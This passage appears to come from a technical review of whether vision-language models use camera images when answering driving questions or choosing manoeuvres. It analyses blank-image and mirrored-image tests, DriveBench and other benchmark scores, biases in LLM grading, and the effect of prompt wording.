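A changed answer is weaker evidence, since it shows only that something about the input mattered. In de Curtò and colleagues' tests, MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered STOP to every blank picture and SLOW to 142 of the 144 real ones. Its dependence was 1.0, the maximum, although it gave almost every road the same answer. The blank-image test showed only that the model could tell a road from a grey rectangle. With frames from another scene, the action stayed the same 98.6% of the time, which showed how little else the model was using.

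A blank image can itself convey information. A human driver whose windscreen suddenly turned grey would have good reason to stop. A blank image is also probably unlike anything in the model's training data. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that training data never include absent or mismatched images, so models don't learn what to answer without an image and instead fill in a likely one from the question. If so, the default action reflects the images the model associates with the prompt. These may not show an ordinary empty road, since people tend to photograph what is noteworthy.

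Research on image classifiers shows how much an unfamiliar input can distort a result. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way still reached 63.53%, so lost information accounts for at most about 13 points of the 76-point fall. The rest occurred because the first classifier had not been trained on such images.

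Using black for the blank image is no safer than using another colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photographs and found that a standard classifier drifted towards answers such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which is roughly what the patchwork looked like. A vision transformer, which handles a picture as a set of separate patches, did much better when they removed the patches from its input instead of painting them black. Black pixels are also an input to a driving model, but the size of the effect may differ because these experiments left part of each photograph visible, while a fully blank camera leaves no scene to misread.

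*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the usual way to quantify the distortion caused by altered inputs, which is to compare how often a model gives each answer on intact and on altered inputs. Cramér's V makes essentially the same comparison, so a high V could mean that the model uses the scene or that the blank picture has distorted its answers, and V alone is not enough to tell which.

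If a grey image, noise and a missing image all produce the same action, that action is less likely to be due to the oddity of one particular replacement. Real pictures that call for different actions provide better evidence. If the model brakes when the car ahead is close and proceeds when it is far away, with the same text each time, the difference is hard to attribute to an unnatural input.

### Blanking a trained model or training one without images

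Training a model without images, as with the question-only baselines in visual question answering, avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, because the model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on. But this tests whether the benchmark requires images, while blanking tests whether a particular model uses them.

A model may use images even when a benchmark can be answered without them. Asadi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a model does not need the X-rays to do well on that benchmark. The radiologists presumably looked at the X-rays, though, and some of the multimodal models may have used them too. Asadi and colleagues state that they do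 not claim models never use images.

A poorly trained model may not use the camera image even when the benchmark requires it, and so score badly with or without a picture. A low score from a model trained without images also does not prove that the benchmark requires them, because a better model might use clues in the text that this one did not.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the same driving VLM trained with and without pictures, a closer comparison than one between two unrelated models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of experiment on nuScenes in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. When they blanked the cameras of VAD, a trained planner that also receives ego status, its mean displacement error from the human path rose from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A small network trained on only ego status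 and the driving command had an error of 0.35 metres. With its cameras blank, VAD had much the same useful information as the small network but still did worse. The pictures therefore affected VAD's path, but a planner needs cameras less to score well on this test than the rise to 0.46 metres suggests.

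## Do models that answer questions about traffic scenes need the image?

In tests on DriveBench, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues built from DriveLM, half of the models identified other vehicles' movements about as well from black pictures as from real ones, while the other half did far worse with black pictures. The researchers ran 12 models under 17 settings: the original pictures, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and failed cameras, and completely black pictures. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

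### The questions in DriveBench

DriveBench has 20,498 question-answer pairs. Its core is 1,261 questions about 200 moments of driving, and the other 19,237 pairs are either versions adapted to the damaged pictures or questions about the damage itself. The core includes 200 multiple-choice perception questions about how another road user is moving, and 200 multiple-choice behaviour questions about the car's own steering and speed. The other core questions are open-ended and cover which objects matter, what to notice first and what the car could safely do.

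Xie and colleagues balanced the answers so that "going ahead" is correct for only half of the perception questions. On the behaviour questions, the most common full answer, straight and not moving, is correct about 17% of the time.

They also removed questions that even people found confusing. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, they say they gave priority to questions GPT-4o could answer correctly. That favours GPT-4o's score with real pictures. It may also favour its score with black ones, because any questions GPT-4o got right from clues in the text would have been given priority too.

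### Accuracy with black pictures

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model got right. Most of the percentages come from Xie and colleagues' supplement. Their tables label the runs with black pictures "text-only" or "no image", but the models did receive those pictures.

| Model | Perception, real | Perception, black | Change | Behaviour, real | Behaviour, black | Change |
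|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | +2.0 | 36.5 | 40.0 | +3.5 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 9.0 | +2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | +0.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | −2.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 | −7.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 23.0 | −17.0 | 44.0 | 25.5 | −18.5 |
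| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | −20.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 | −8.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 19.0 | −32.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 56.5 | 23.5 | −33.0 | 27.5 | 21.5 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | −36.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 | +13.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | −37.0 | 26.5 | 30.0 | +3.5 |

With 200 questions of each kind, most of these scores have a 95% margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the small rises and falls mean little. The paper and its supplement give different behaviour scores for LLaVA-NeXT (33.5 and 24.0 in the paper), but both show a fall of similar size.

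On perception, six models stayed within 2.5 points of their score with real pictures, and six lost between 17 and 37 points. Model family is a poor predictor of a model's group. Qwen2-VL 7B's score hardly changed while the 72B version lost more than half of its score, and Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 split the same way.

The six stable scores have different explanations. Dolphins scored far below random guessing with either kind of picture, so its scores are almost no help in determining whether it used the camera. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50.0 because they always chose "Going Ahead", which Xie and colleagues confirmed from the individual answers. When asked, both versions could often name the type of damage to the pictures, so they were receiving the images.

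GPT-4o got 119 of the 200 questions right (59.5%) with black pictures, 19 more than it would have by always answering "going ahead". That is probably too many for luck, so it must have found something useful in the questions. No model did much better than that with real pictures. The best, Qwen2-VL 72B, got 120 right. People scored 93.3% on a sample of 15 moments, so the real pictures do seem to contain the answers.

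As with the hypothetical model Q, equal totals don't show that GPT-4o gave the same answers both times.

The models that lost the most accuracy fell below 33%, the score for guessing among three options, and well below the 50% for always answering "going ahead". They can't have fallen back on the most common answer, so they must often have chosen a turn or declined to choose. Both are scored as wrong, so some of the lowest scores in the table may come from sensible refusals.

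Qwen2-VL 72B answered 27 more of the 200 behaviour questions correctly with a black picture than with the real scene. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. A black picture contains no information about the road, so the model most likely drew wrong conclusions from the real pictures, and its default answers happened to be right more often. A car's speed is hard to judge from still pictures, and even people got only about two-thirds of these questions right.

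Damaged pictures, which still show part of the scene, often made little difference to the models either. In fog, people's accuracy on perception questions fell from 93.3% to 33.3% in the small sample, while GPT-4o's went from 59% to 61%. Without the black-picture results, readers could mistake GPT-4o's steady score for robustness to bad weather.

Whether a model needs the image also depends on the dataset. Xie and colleagues tested four of the models on BDD-OIA, a driving dataset labelled with suitable actions, and scored them with F1, which penalises both wrong actions and missed ones. With black pictures, Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 to 15.4, although its score had not fallen on DriveBench. LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 27.0 to 17.6 and Qwen2-VL 7B from 20.7 to 15.4. Three of the four models had the same black-picture score, 15.44, which suggests that they had all defaulted to the same answer.

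### How a question gives away its answer

DriveBench's questions name a camera as well as the object's coordinates, which gives a stronger clue to how the object is moving than coordinates alone. An object in the middle of the rear view is probably following in the same lane, while one at the edge of a side view is more likely to be crossing or turning. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 7B black images, plotted its answers by camera and position, and concluded that the model could be guessing from these details.

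An object's position in the image can mislead a model even when the model has the image. In one example, GPT-4o said an SUV about a fifth of the way across the front view was turning left when it was turning right. The researchers attribute the mistake to the model judging the SUV's movement from its position in the frame.

To keep the question from revealing where the object was, Xie and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn around the object in the image and asked about "the object inside red bounding box". Blacking out the image then removed the box too. They ran this control on Qwen2-VL 7B. In a separate experiment, they kept the coordinates and added the two previous frames to see whether a short history would reduce the guessing.

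| How Qwen2-VL 7B received the question | Real pictures | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, one frame | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Coordinates, with two earlier frames | 61.0% | 51.5% |
| Red box, one frame | 56.0% | 50.0% |

With neither scene nor coordinates, the model always answered "Going Ahead" and scored 50%. With coordinates, it got 13 more of the 200 questions right. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if the coordinates were a clue, and it is easier to interpret because the model's answer never changed in the red-box test. The gap between real and black pictures was also larger with the red box (6 points) than with coordinates (2.5 points), because the coordinates made up for part of what the model lost with the picture.

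Xie and colleagues take the 51.5% score with three black frames as evidence that a history doesn't stop the model from guessing. But that score is so close to 50% that the model may have barely used the coordinates in that run. With real pictures, the longer history raised the score by only 2 points, or four questions.

### A model trained on driving questions

DriveLM-Agent is the only model in the table that Xie and colleagues trained further on DriveLM's questions. They also tested it on DriveLM's original, unbalanced data, using two kinds of blank input: black images, made by setting all pixels to zero, and visual features set to zero.

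| Input | Perception | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Zeroed pixels | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| Zeroed features | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

DriveLM-Agent's perception score falls by 31 points when it is given black pictures, but by only 5 points when the features are zeroed. The second result fits the data better, because a model that always answers "going ahead" would score 90.7% on these questions. A tester who used only black pictures would therefore probably overestimate how much DriveLM-Agent depends on its cameras.

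The black pictures must have pushed the model away from answering "going ahead". If that answer is correct at least 90% of the time and the model scored only 64.9%, it gave some other answer to at least a quarter of the questions. A likely reason is that the encoder turns a black picture into ordinary, non-zero features, which the language part uses as evidence about a scene. All-zero features may have too little effect to shift the model from its default. The reverse can also happen. De Curtò and colleagues' SmolVLM usually kept its action when given a grey picture, but not when given no picture.

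Zeroed features come closer to showing what DriveLM-Agent learned to answer without visual evidence, while a black picture is closer to what it would receive if its cameras went dark.

The model had learned something from pictures, since it lost 31 points on behaviour questions with black pictures and 23 with zeroed features. In training, it came to rely on the image much more for questions where always giving the same answer would not work.

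On DriveBench's more balanced questions, the same model scored 40.0% on perception with real pictures, 10 points below what it would have scored by always answering "going ahead". Rebalancing alone would cut the score for that constant answer from about 90% to 50%, so it can't explain the model's whole fall from 95.6%. The low score is even more surprising because DriveBench took its 200 moments from DriveLM's training set, which DriveLM-Agent had presumably already seen. One possible cause is the prompt, which requires an explanation along with the choice, whereas DriveLM's answers are short.

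### How scoring rewards invented answers

Multiple-choice accuracy falls when a model starts choosing wrong options. But open-ended answers need a different score, and the usual ones often don't reflect that the image is missing.

Text-overlap measures compare a model's wording with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual score is

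$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the reference is "The action is to keep going at the same speed", which has ten words. The response "The action is to brake suddenly" has six words and shares the first four with the reference, so it scores 8/16, or 0.50. "Carry on without changing speed" means the same as the reference but shares only the word "speed", so it scores 2/15, or 0.13. The dangerous answer scores almost four times as high as the correct one because it follows the template.

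DriveLM-Agent learned DriveLM's templates in training. On planning questions, its ROUGE-L score was 53.1 with real pictures and 46.8 with black ones. GPT-4o, whose answers are longer and don't follow the templates, scored 6.5 with real pictures, about a seventh of DriveLM-Agent's score with black ones.

Grading by another language model avoids some of this, since it can recognise a paraphrase. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo with detailed marking instructions. They gave it the correct answer, the model's response and, depending on the task, the question and a written description of the object, but not the picture. The table gives its marks out of 100 for the multiple-choice perception questions, the prediction questions (what to notice first) and the planning questions (what the car could do). It leaves out the behaviour questions because the paper and supplement give conflicting marks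 for several models.

| Model | Perception, real | Perception, black | Prediction, real | Prediction, black | Planning, real | Planning, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9 | 43.6 | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3 | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 22.6 | 60.0 | 46.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 4.9 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.4 | 32.7 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 33.6 | 33.3 | 37.0 | 24.0 | 34.3 | 38.9 |
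| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 4.2 | 35.1 | 28.4 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| InternVL2 8B | 46.6 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Oryx | 18.0 | 20.9 | 48.1 | 12.8 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 38.2 | 21.5 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Dolphins | 6.5 | 8.4 | 32.7 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 22.4 | 12.5 | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

How much a model needs the image depends heavily on the type of question. With black pictures, DriveLM-Agent lost almost all its marks on prediction questions, where a good answer has to name particular objects, but hardly any on planning. Advice such as slowing down and keeping a safe distance suits many scenes, so a model can write a respectable plan for a road it has not seen. Four models got higher planning marks with black pictures. The prediction averages are less certain because there are only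 61 prediction questions.

InternVL2's perception results show how much a model's marks can differ from its accuracy. When the pictures were replaced with black ones, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 23.5%, but its mark rose from 46.6 to 52.5. The marking instructions give 50 points for the correct option and up to 50 for the explanation. Even if every correct response had earned full marks, the wrong ones would have needed an average of about 38 of the 50 points for their explanations of black pictures to bring the overall mark to 52.5.

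The grader doesn't seem to have followed its instructions consistently either. With real pictures, Oryx chose the right option 51% of the time, so its average should have been at least 25.5 points, but the recorded average is 18.0.

Individual examples show how answers to black pictures earned points. When Qwen2-VL 72B correctly guessed "going ahead" from a black picture, the grader gave it 10 of 15 points for awareness of environmental conditions and 5 of 10 for recognising the object, although the response described no weather and named no object. In another example, the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the real picture, the model recommended stopping at a stop sign and got 43 out of 100. With a black one, it guessed that the object was probably a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing or stopping, and got 77. Both recommendations were wrong, but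 only the first lost most of its points for the action.

More context makes the grader somewhat more accurate. Xie and colleagues had it mark one response that advised slowing down or stopping when the correct action was to carry on. The response scored 86 when the grader had only the correct answer and the marking instructions, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well, which is still generous for the wrong action.

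### Giving the model the scene in words

*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 16,185 question-answer pairs from 2,610 driving scenarios, which drivers of production cars recorded in 148 Chinese cities. The models chose actions such as changing lanes, turning or stopping, and the correct answers came from what the drivers did. On average, the accuracy of 12 models fell by 3.3 percentage points without "vision" input, 4.1 without "language" input and 8.0 without either.

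Hao and colleagues withheld text, not images, though these figures are easy to mistake for blank-image results. The "vision" and "language" inputs are both written questions and answers, the first about what is in the scene, such as whether construction blocks the lane, and the second about what this means for the car. Every prompt includes three camera frames, the navigation instruction and vehicle speeds.

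The drops therefore measure how much a written description of the scene helps when the model already has the pictures. Average accuracy was 90.7% with both kinds of text and 82.7% with neither. Repeated runs of two models varied by only a few tenths of a point, so this difference is not noise. A model that read the frames perfectly would presumably gain less from a description of them.

Hao and colleagues also looked at cases that GPT-4.1 got right with the text and wrong without it. Without the text, the model tended to stay in its lane even when construction blocked the way, and to stop at traffic lights whatever they showed. It chose these familiar default actions even though its prompt included the relevant pictures. The cases are all failures, so they don't show how often the model chooses a default.

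### Results for newer models

Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, removed the image altogether. They wrote 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries, in which the right action often depends on local rules. The model has to work out the country from signs, number plates and road markings. They tried to word the questions so that nobody could answer them from the text alone. In a further condition, they added the relevant traffic rule to the prompt.

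| Model | Picture | No picture | Picture and rule | Rule, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 45.5% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 77.7% | 64.6% |

All three models lost 11 to 15 points without the image, so all of them used it, but they still kept more than three-quarters of their accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the remaining accuracy to models defaulting to cautious answers, since slowing down or yielding is often the right answer to a prediction or planning question.

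Every model scored higher with the written rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. The rule may have raised scores partly by hinting at the answer, because the handbook behind these rules also lists the expected action for each situation. It may also have supplied information about foreign traffic law that the models lacked and that a better view of the road would not provide.

Gangisetty and colleagues' results with real pictures suggest that a bias towards "yes" or "no" led their six small models to give confident answers to blanks when they didn't refuse. On questions about bad weather, Moondream 2B favoured "yes" and was right 76.0% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM favoured "no", with 43.8% and 85.8%. A bias towards "yes" does well at night, when the driver should turn on the headlights and slow down. Moondream scored 80.2% on night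 scenes and 36.6% on clear days.

Gangisetty and colleagues also changed the weather in clear pictures to fog, rain or snow while keeping the rest of the scene the same. On average, the models changed their answers in 29% of cases, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. The researchers consider this too low. That is plausible for Moondream, but the right rate depends on the questions. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not necessarily to one about whether there is a traffic light.

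There appear to be no published blank-image or text-only results on driving questions for the frontier models of 2026. Researchers are testing some newer open models on such questions in other ways. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, evaluates the robustness of Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5-10B. The nearest no-image results come from general 3D reasoning. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored almost the same without images on three kinds of task and lost up to 60 points on others. Many of the scores that barely changed came from models giving the same answer every time, which matched the most frequent label, as LLaVA-1.5 did on DriveBench.

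## Do general models that choose a manoeuvre look at the road?

De Curtò and colleagues found that two of five larger VLMs changed their manoeuvre with the distance to the car ahead, but neither reliably connected LEFT and RIGHT with the sides of the road. The models chose between STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT and RIGHT without being given speeds or distances, so they could match their actions to the traffic only by using the picture.

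The five larger models ran on providers' servers. Each received 144 frames under eight conditions, for 5,760 requests in all. The table shows how often each model repeated the action it had first given for the real frame.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture again | 97.9% | 87.5% | 100% | 59.0% | 20.8% |
| Grey picture | 39.6% | 22.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 22.9% |
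| Random pixels | 39.6% | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| No picture | 39.6% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Frame from another scenario | 33.3% | 47.9% | 98.6% | 42.4% | 20.8% |
| Mutual information with distance (bits) | 0.408 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.122 |

### Two models that react to distance

On the real frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose STOP 57 times, SLOW 37 times and LEFT 50 times. The median distance to the car ahead was 5.0 metres for STOP, 26.8 for SLOW and 33.2 for LEFT. Nothing in the prompt suggested this order. When the model was given a grey picture, random pixels or no picture, it chose STOP all 432 times.

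The model's default action, the one it gives for a blank image, is STOP. It also chose STOP on 57 of the 144 real frames, typically with a car just ahead, which accounts for the 39.6% agreement with blank. That agreement doesn't mean the model was blind 40% of the time.

Agreement was even lower, at 33.3%, with a frame from another scenario. De Curtò and colleagues remark that a different real scene changes Qwen's action more often than no scene at all. That is roughly what we should expect. If two frames have nothing to do with each other, the chance that Qwen picks the same action for both is

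$$\left(\tfrac{57}{144}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{37}{144}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{50}{144}\right)^2 \approx 34.3\%.$$

A blank matches slightly more often because it always produces STOP, Qwen's most common action.

Distance explains only about a quarter of the entropy in Qwen's actions, or 0.408 of about 1.56 bits. Entropy here is the amount of information needed to specify which of the three actions Qwen chose. Qwen also would not drive well, because it never chose STRAIGHT on a real frame and usually chose LEFT when the road was clear.

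Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner, which has 33 billion parameters, used all five actions but tracked distance less closely. It chose STRAIGHT less often when an obstacle was within 18 metres, but still did so on 39 of those 81 frames (48%), compared with 47 of the other 63 (75%). It answered SLOW to a grey picture and STOP to random pixels.

### Detecting a picture without reading it

MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose SLOW on nearly every real frame and STOP on every grey one. It also chose STOP when given random pixels or no picture. On real frames, its few choices other than SLOW had no clear connection with the traffic, as the 0.028 bits of mutual information could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

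SmolVLM, one of the four small models, responded instead to whether there was a picture at all. Its answers on the real frames matched its answers with a grey picture 90.3% of the time and its answers with no picture 9.7% of the time, which adds up to exactly 100%. The simplest explanation is that SmolVLM used only two actions on the real frames, and gave one of them for every grey picture and the other whenever the picture was missing. In a separate experiment with the same standard prompt, it used just two actions, and the more common one made up 89% of its answers.

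If so, the two models have much the same fault. Each chooses the same action for nearly every road, and they score at opposite extremes on a blank-image test only because MiniCPM treats a grey image as a missing picture and SmolVLM treats it as a road.

The other three small models varied their actions even less. In simulated driving with a drone and a ground vehicle, Qwen2-VL-2B chose a single action at every step on each, and Qwen2-VL-7B chose a single action at least 98% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose a single action at every step on the ground vehicle and 93% of the time on the drone. But these are the models that failed the check on whether images were loading properly, so a software fault may be the cause.

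SmolVLM varied its actions more, especially on the drone, where its most common action made up only 48.5% of the total. Yet scene geometry accounted for just 8% of that variation. A model can therefore choose many different manoeuvres without basing most of the changes on the road.

### A model that contradicts itself

Kimi-K3 repeated its answer to an identical picture only 21% of the time, about the 20% expected from picking one of five actions at random. Its agreement with every other kind of input was also close to 20%. Without the repeat test, it would have appeared to depend on the image, because it used all five actions and its choices shared 0.122 bits of information with distance (p = 0.030).

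The result may depend on how the researchers ran the model. The 1,024-token limit cut off most of its replies. With 4,096 tokens and a required output format, it nearly always answered, but it used only 36 tokens on average, too few for much reasoning. So De Curtò and colleagues don't claim that the model is inherently random.

Kimi-K2.6 was excluded because 28% of its replies were unreadable even at the higher limit. In its readable replies, it seemed to brake when farther away (a median of 27.3 metres) and proceed when closer (a median of 6.2 metres), though the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Its median response time was 11.3 seconds, long enough for a car at the simulator's lowest default speed to travel over 200 metres.

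### The mirror test

Suppose a model chooses LEFT because a slow car is ahead and the left lane is free. In a mirrored frame the free lane is on the right, so the model should choose RIGHT. The distance to the car ahead stays the same, so mirroring should not change whether the model brakes.

Qwen never switched from LEFT to RIGHT when the 50 frames where it had chosen LEFT were mirrored. It chose SLOW on 25 of the mirrored frames, LEFT on 24 and STOP on one. Mirroring clearly affected its answers, since it changed its answer only 2% of the time when shown an identical picture again, but the effect had nothing to do with direction. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that LEFT meant something like "the road is clear, proceed around".

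A driver who prefers to overtake on the left might choose LEFT in both versions if both lanes were free, so some of the 24 unchanged answers could be reasonable. But that preference hardly explains why Qwen never chose RIGHT in more than 1,100 requests across all conditions.

Cosmos3's reported result of 0 correct exchanges out of 13 is less reliable. Even if the 13 frames were independent, a true rate of around 20% could produce no successes. The paper's breakdown also lists two LEFT frames that became RIGHT, which would be correct exchanges, and its counts don't add up to the stated totals. Two out of 13 would still be poor. Kimi-K3 got 9 out of 40, about what random choices would give.

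The ordinary program that measured distances from the pixels swapped LEFT and RIGHT correctly in all 10 cases where it chose a direction, so the frames did contain enough information to tell left from right.

The view from above may be one difficulty. The road runs across the picture, so the car's left and right are above and below it on the screen, and a model has to translate that vertical relation into the driver's left or right. Related models seem to do worse on vertical relations than on horizontal ones. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then replaced the picture with a grey one. With two possible answers, its accuracy on left and right fell from 82% to 49%, so those answers depended on the picture. Its accuracy on above and below was 59% with the picture and 60%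 without it. They report the same contrast across 14 models.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested the same 7B model on pictures and their reflections. It gave the same left-or-right answer to both versions on only 8.6% of questions. It answered both versions correctly on 85% of left-right questions and 65% of up-down ones. A model that always gave the same answer would be right about exactly one version each time, so the 65% means this model often used the picture for vertical relations, at least on these questions.

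So the mirror test doesn't show that such models can't tell left from right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may be able to identify the object on the left of a photograph but fail to connect the layout of a road with a lane change.

### Asking for the scene before the action

A second set of tests makes it less likely that the models didn't know which side of the screen was the car's left. De Curtò and colleagues enlarged the frames for six smaller models, marked the model's own car, and added a 10-metre ruler and a legend giving the lane directions. Each model described the scene in a fixed format, and a set of rules turned the description into an action.

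| | Balanced accuracy, near or far | Mean error in distance (m) | Correct left-right exchanges | Crashes in 12 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only program | 100% | 0.09 | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 13.1 | 9 of 93 | 1 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 85.8% | 16.0 | 0 of 43 | 8 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 64.1% | 11.0 | 4 of 199 | 1 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 53.4% | 6.2 | 15 of 112 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 53.7 | 0 of 1 | 12 |
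| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.5% | 15.3 | 16 of 134 | 1 |

Even with the directions spelled out, no model swapped left and right correctly in more than about 13% of cases. Two of the models were fairly good at judging whether the car ahead was near, and the researchers later combined those two into a hazard monitor.

Ranking the models by crashes would give a very different order. Gemma 4 was one of the two best at recognising a nearby car, yet it crashed in 8 of 12 episodes, while four other models crashed once each. Qwen3.5's good record came largely from choosing SLOW in 308 of 310 decisions. Ministral 3 had the smallest distance error of the six, but it did so by treating nearly everything as close, recognising 99.5% of the near cases and only 7.4% of the others.

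De Curtò and colleagues also gave Gemma 4 a forward-facing camera on a simulated rover, so left and right in the picture matched the rover's own. It reached the goal in 8 of 25 runs with normal pictures and 8 of 25 with mirrored ones, while random instructions reached it in 14. Gemma 4 never chose RIGHT with either kind of picture, so the view from above can't be the whole explanation. But it chose STOP on over 80% of steps, which left few chances to test whether it could tell left from right, and the researchers describe this part as exploratory.

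### How much depends on the prompt

De Curtò and colleagues varied the prompt and made 100 requests for each combination of model and prompt. The first figure in the table is the share of replies that gave the model's most common action, and the second is dependence.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37%, 0.63 | 98%, 1.00 | 89%, 0.11 |
| Reason before answering | 48%, 0.99 | 49%, 0.97 | – |
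| Include worked examples | 96%, 1.00 | 64%, 1.00 | 100%, 0.00 |
| Warn against repeating one action | 93%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.82 | 92%, 0.08 |
| Minimal wording | – | – | 48%, 0.53 |

The warning told the model that earlier controllers had failed by giving the same action on every frame, and that different images must produce different actions. With this warning, Qwen gave one action 93% of the time, up from 37%. Worked examples had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that such prompts push a model towards whichever action the format makes most prominent. That may be true of Qwen, but it isn't a general rule, because MiniCPM's actions became more varied with both prompts.

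Qwen's dependence rose to 1.00 under the two prompts that led it to choose one action for almost every road image and another for every blank image, as MiniCPM did with the standard prompt. Choosing a prompt by its blank-image score would therefore favour these two over the standard prompt, even though Qwen responded to distance under the standard prompt.

More varied answers aren't necessarily better. When MiniCPM reasoned before answering, its most common action fell from 98% to 49% of replies, but the published figures don't show whether the new actions suited the traffic. A poor result with one prompt is also weak evidence about what a model can do with another.

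### Stronger models and real cameras

All these results come from one research group, which mostly used clean synthetic images of a road seen from above. General models were probably trained on far fewer of these than photographs taken through a windscreen. The group ran the whole test of the five larger models twice, 30 minutes apart, and reached the same conclusion about each model both times. This makes a chance result less likely, but both runs used the same frames and prompt. The models are also small or fairly old by late-2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on the strongest current models.

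Ramabadran and colleagues' real-car trial gives some indirect evidence that general models use the camera images. GPT-6 Astra completed a 127-metre course with one left turn and two right turns, using camera frames and readings of speed and steering but no position data. No constant action could complete that course, and it is hard to see how the model could have done it without the images. But in 8 of the four models' 11 attempts, the model misidentified which side of the first diagonal line of cones the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as showing which edge of the lane it marked. These models were using the images but misinterpreting them, and a blank-image test would not detect that fault. Each model had only one trial of up to three linked attempts, so the success and failure rates are very uncertain.

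General models show a similar weakness on rendered scenes outside driving. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on statements about how objects were arranged in space. An object's position or size in the flat picture suggested the right answer for half of the statements and the wrong one for the rest. At low reasoning effort, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the flat picture was misleading. Given the objects' ground coordinates and definitions of the relations, they got 99 to 100% right. Their main difficulty was working out the layout from the picture, which choosing a lane also requires.

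The closest test of manoeuvres on real road photographs is the part of DriveAnswer that asks whether to proceed, slow or stop. Nguyen and colleagues tested five general models on it. With all the necessary views, the models scored between 6.2% and 63.4%, below the 77.0% for always answering "slow". The researchers then removed some of the evidence needed for the decision but left other camera views in place, so the correct response was to abstain. Four models still chose a manoeuvre every time, and the fifth did so 97.5% of the time.

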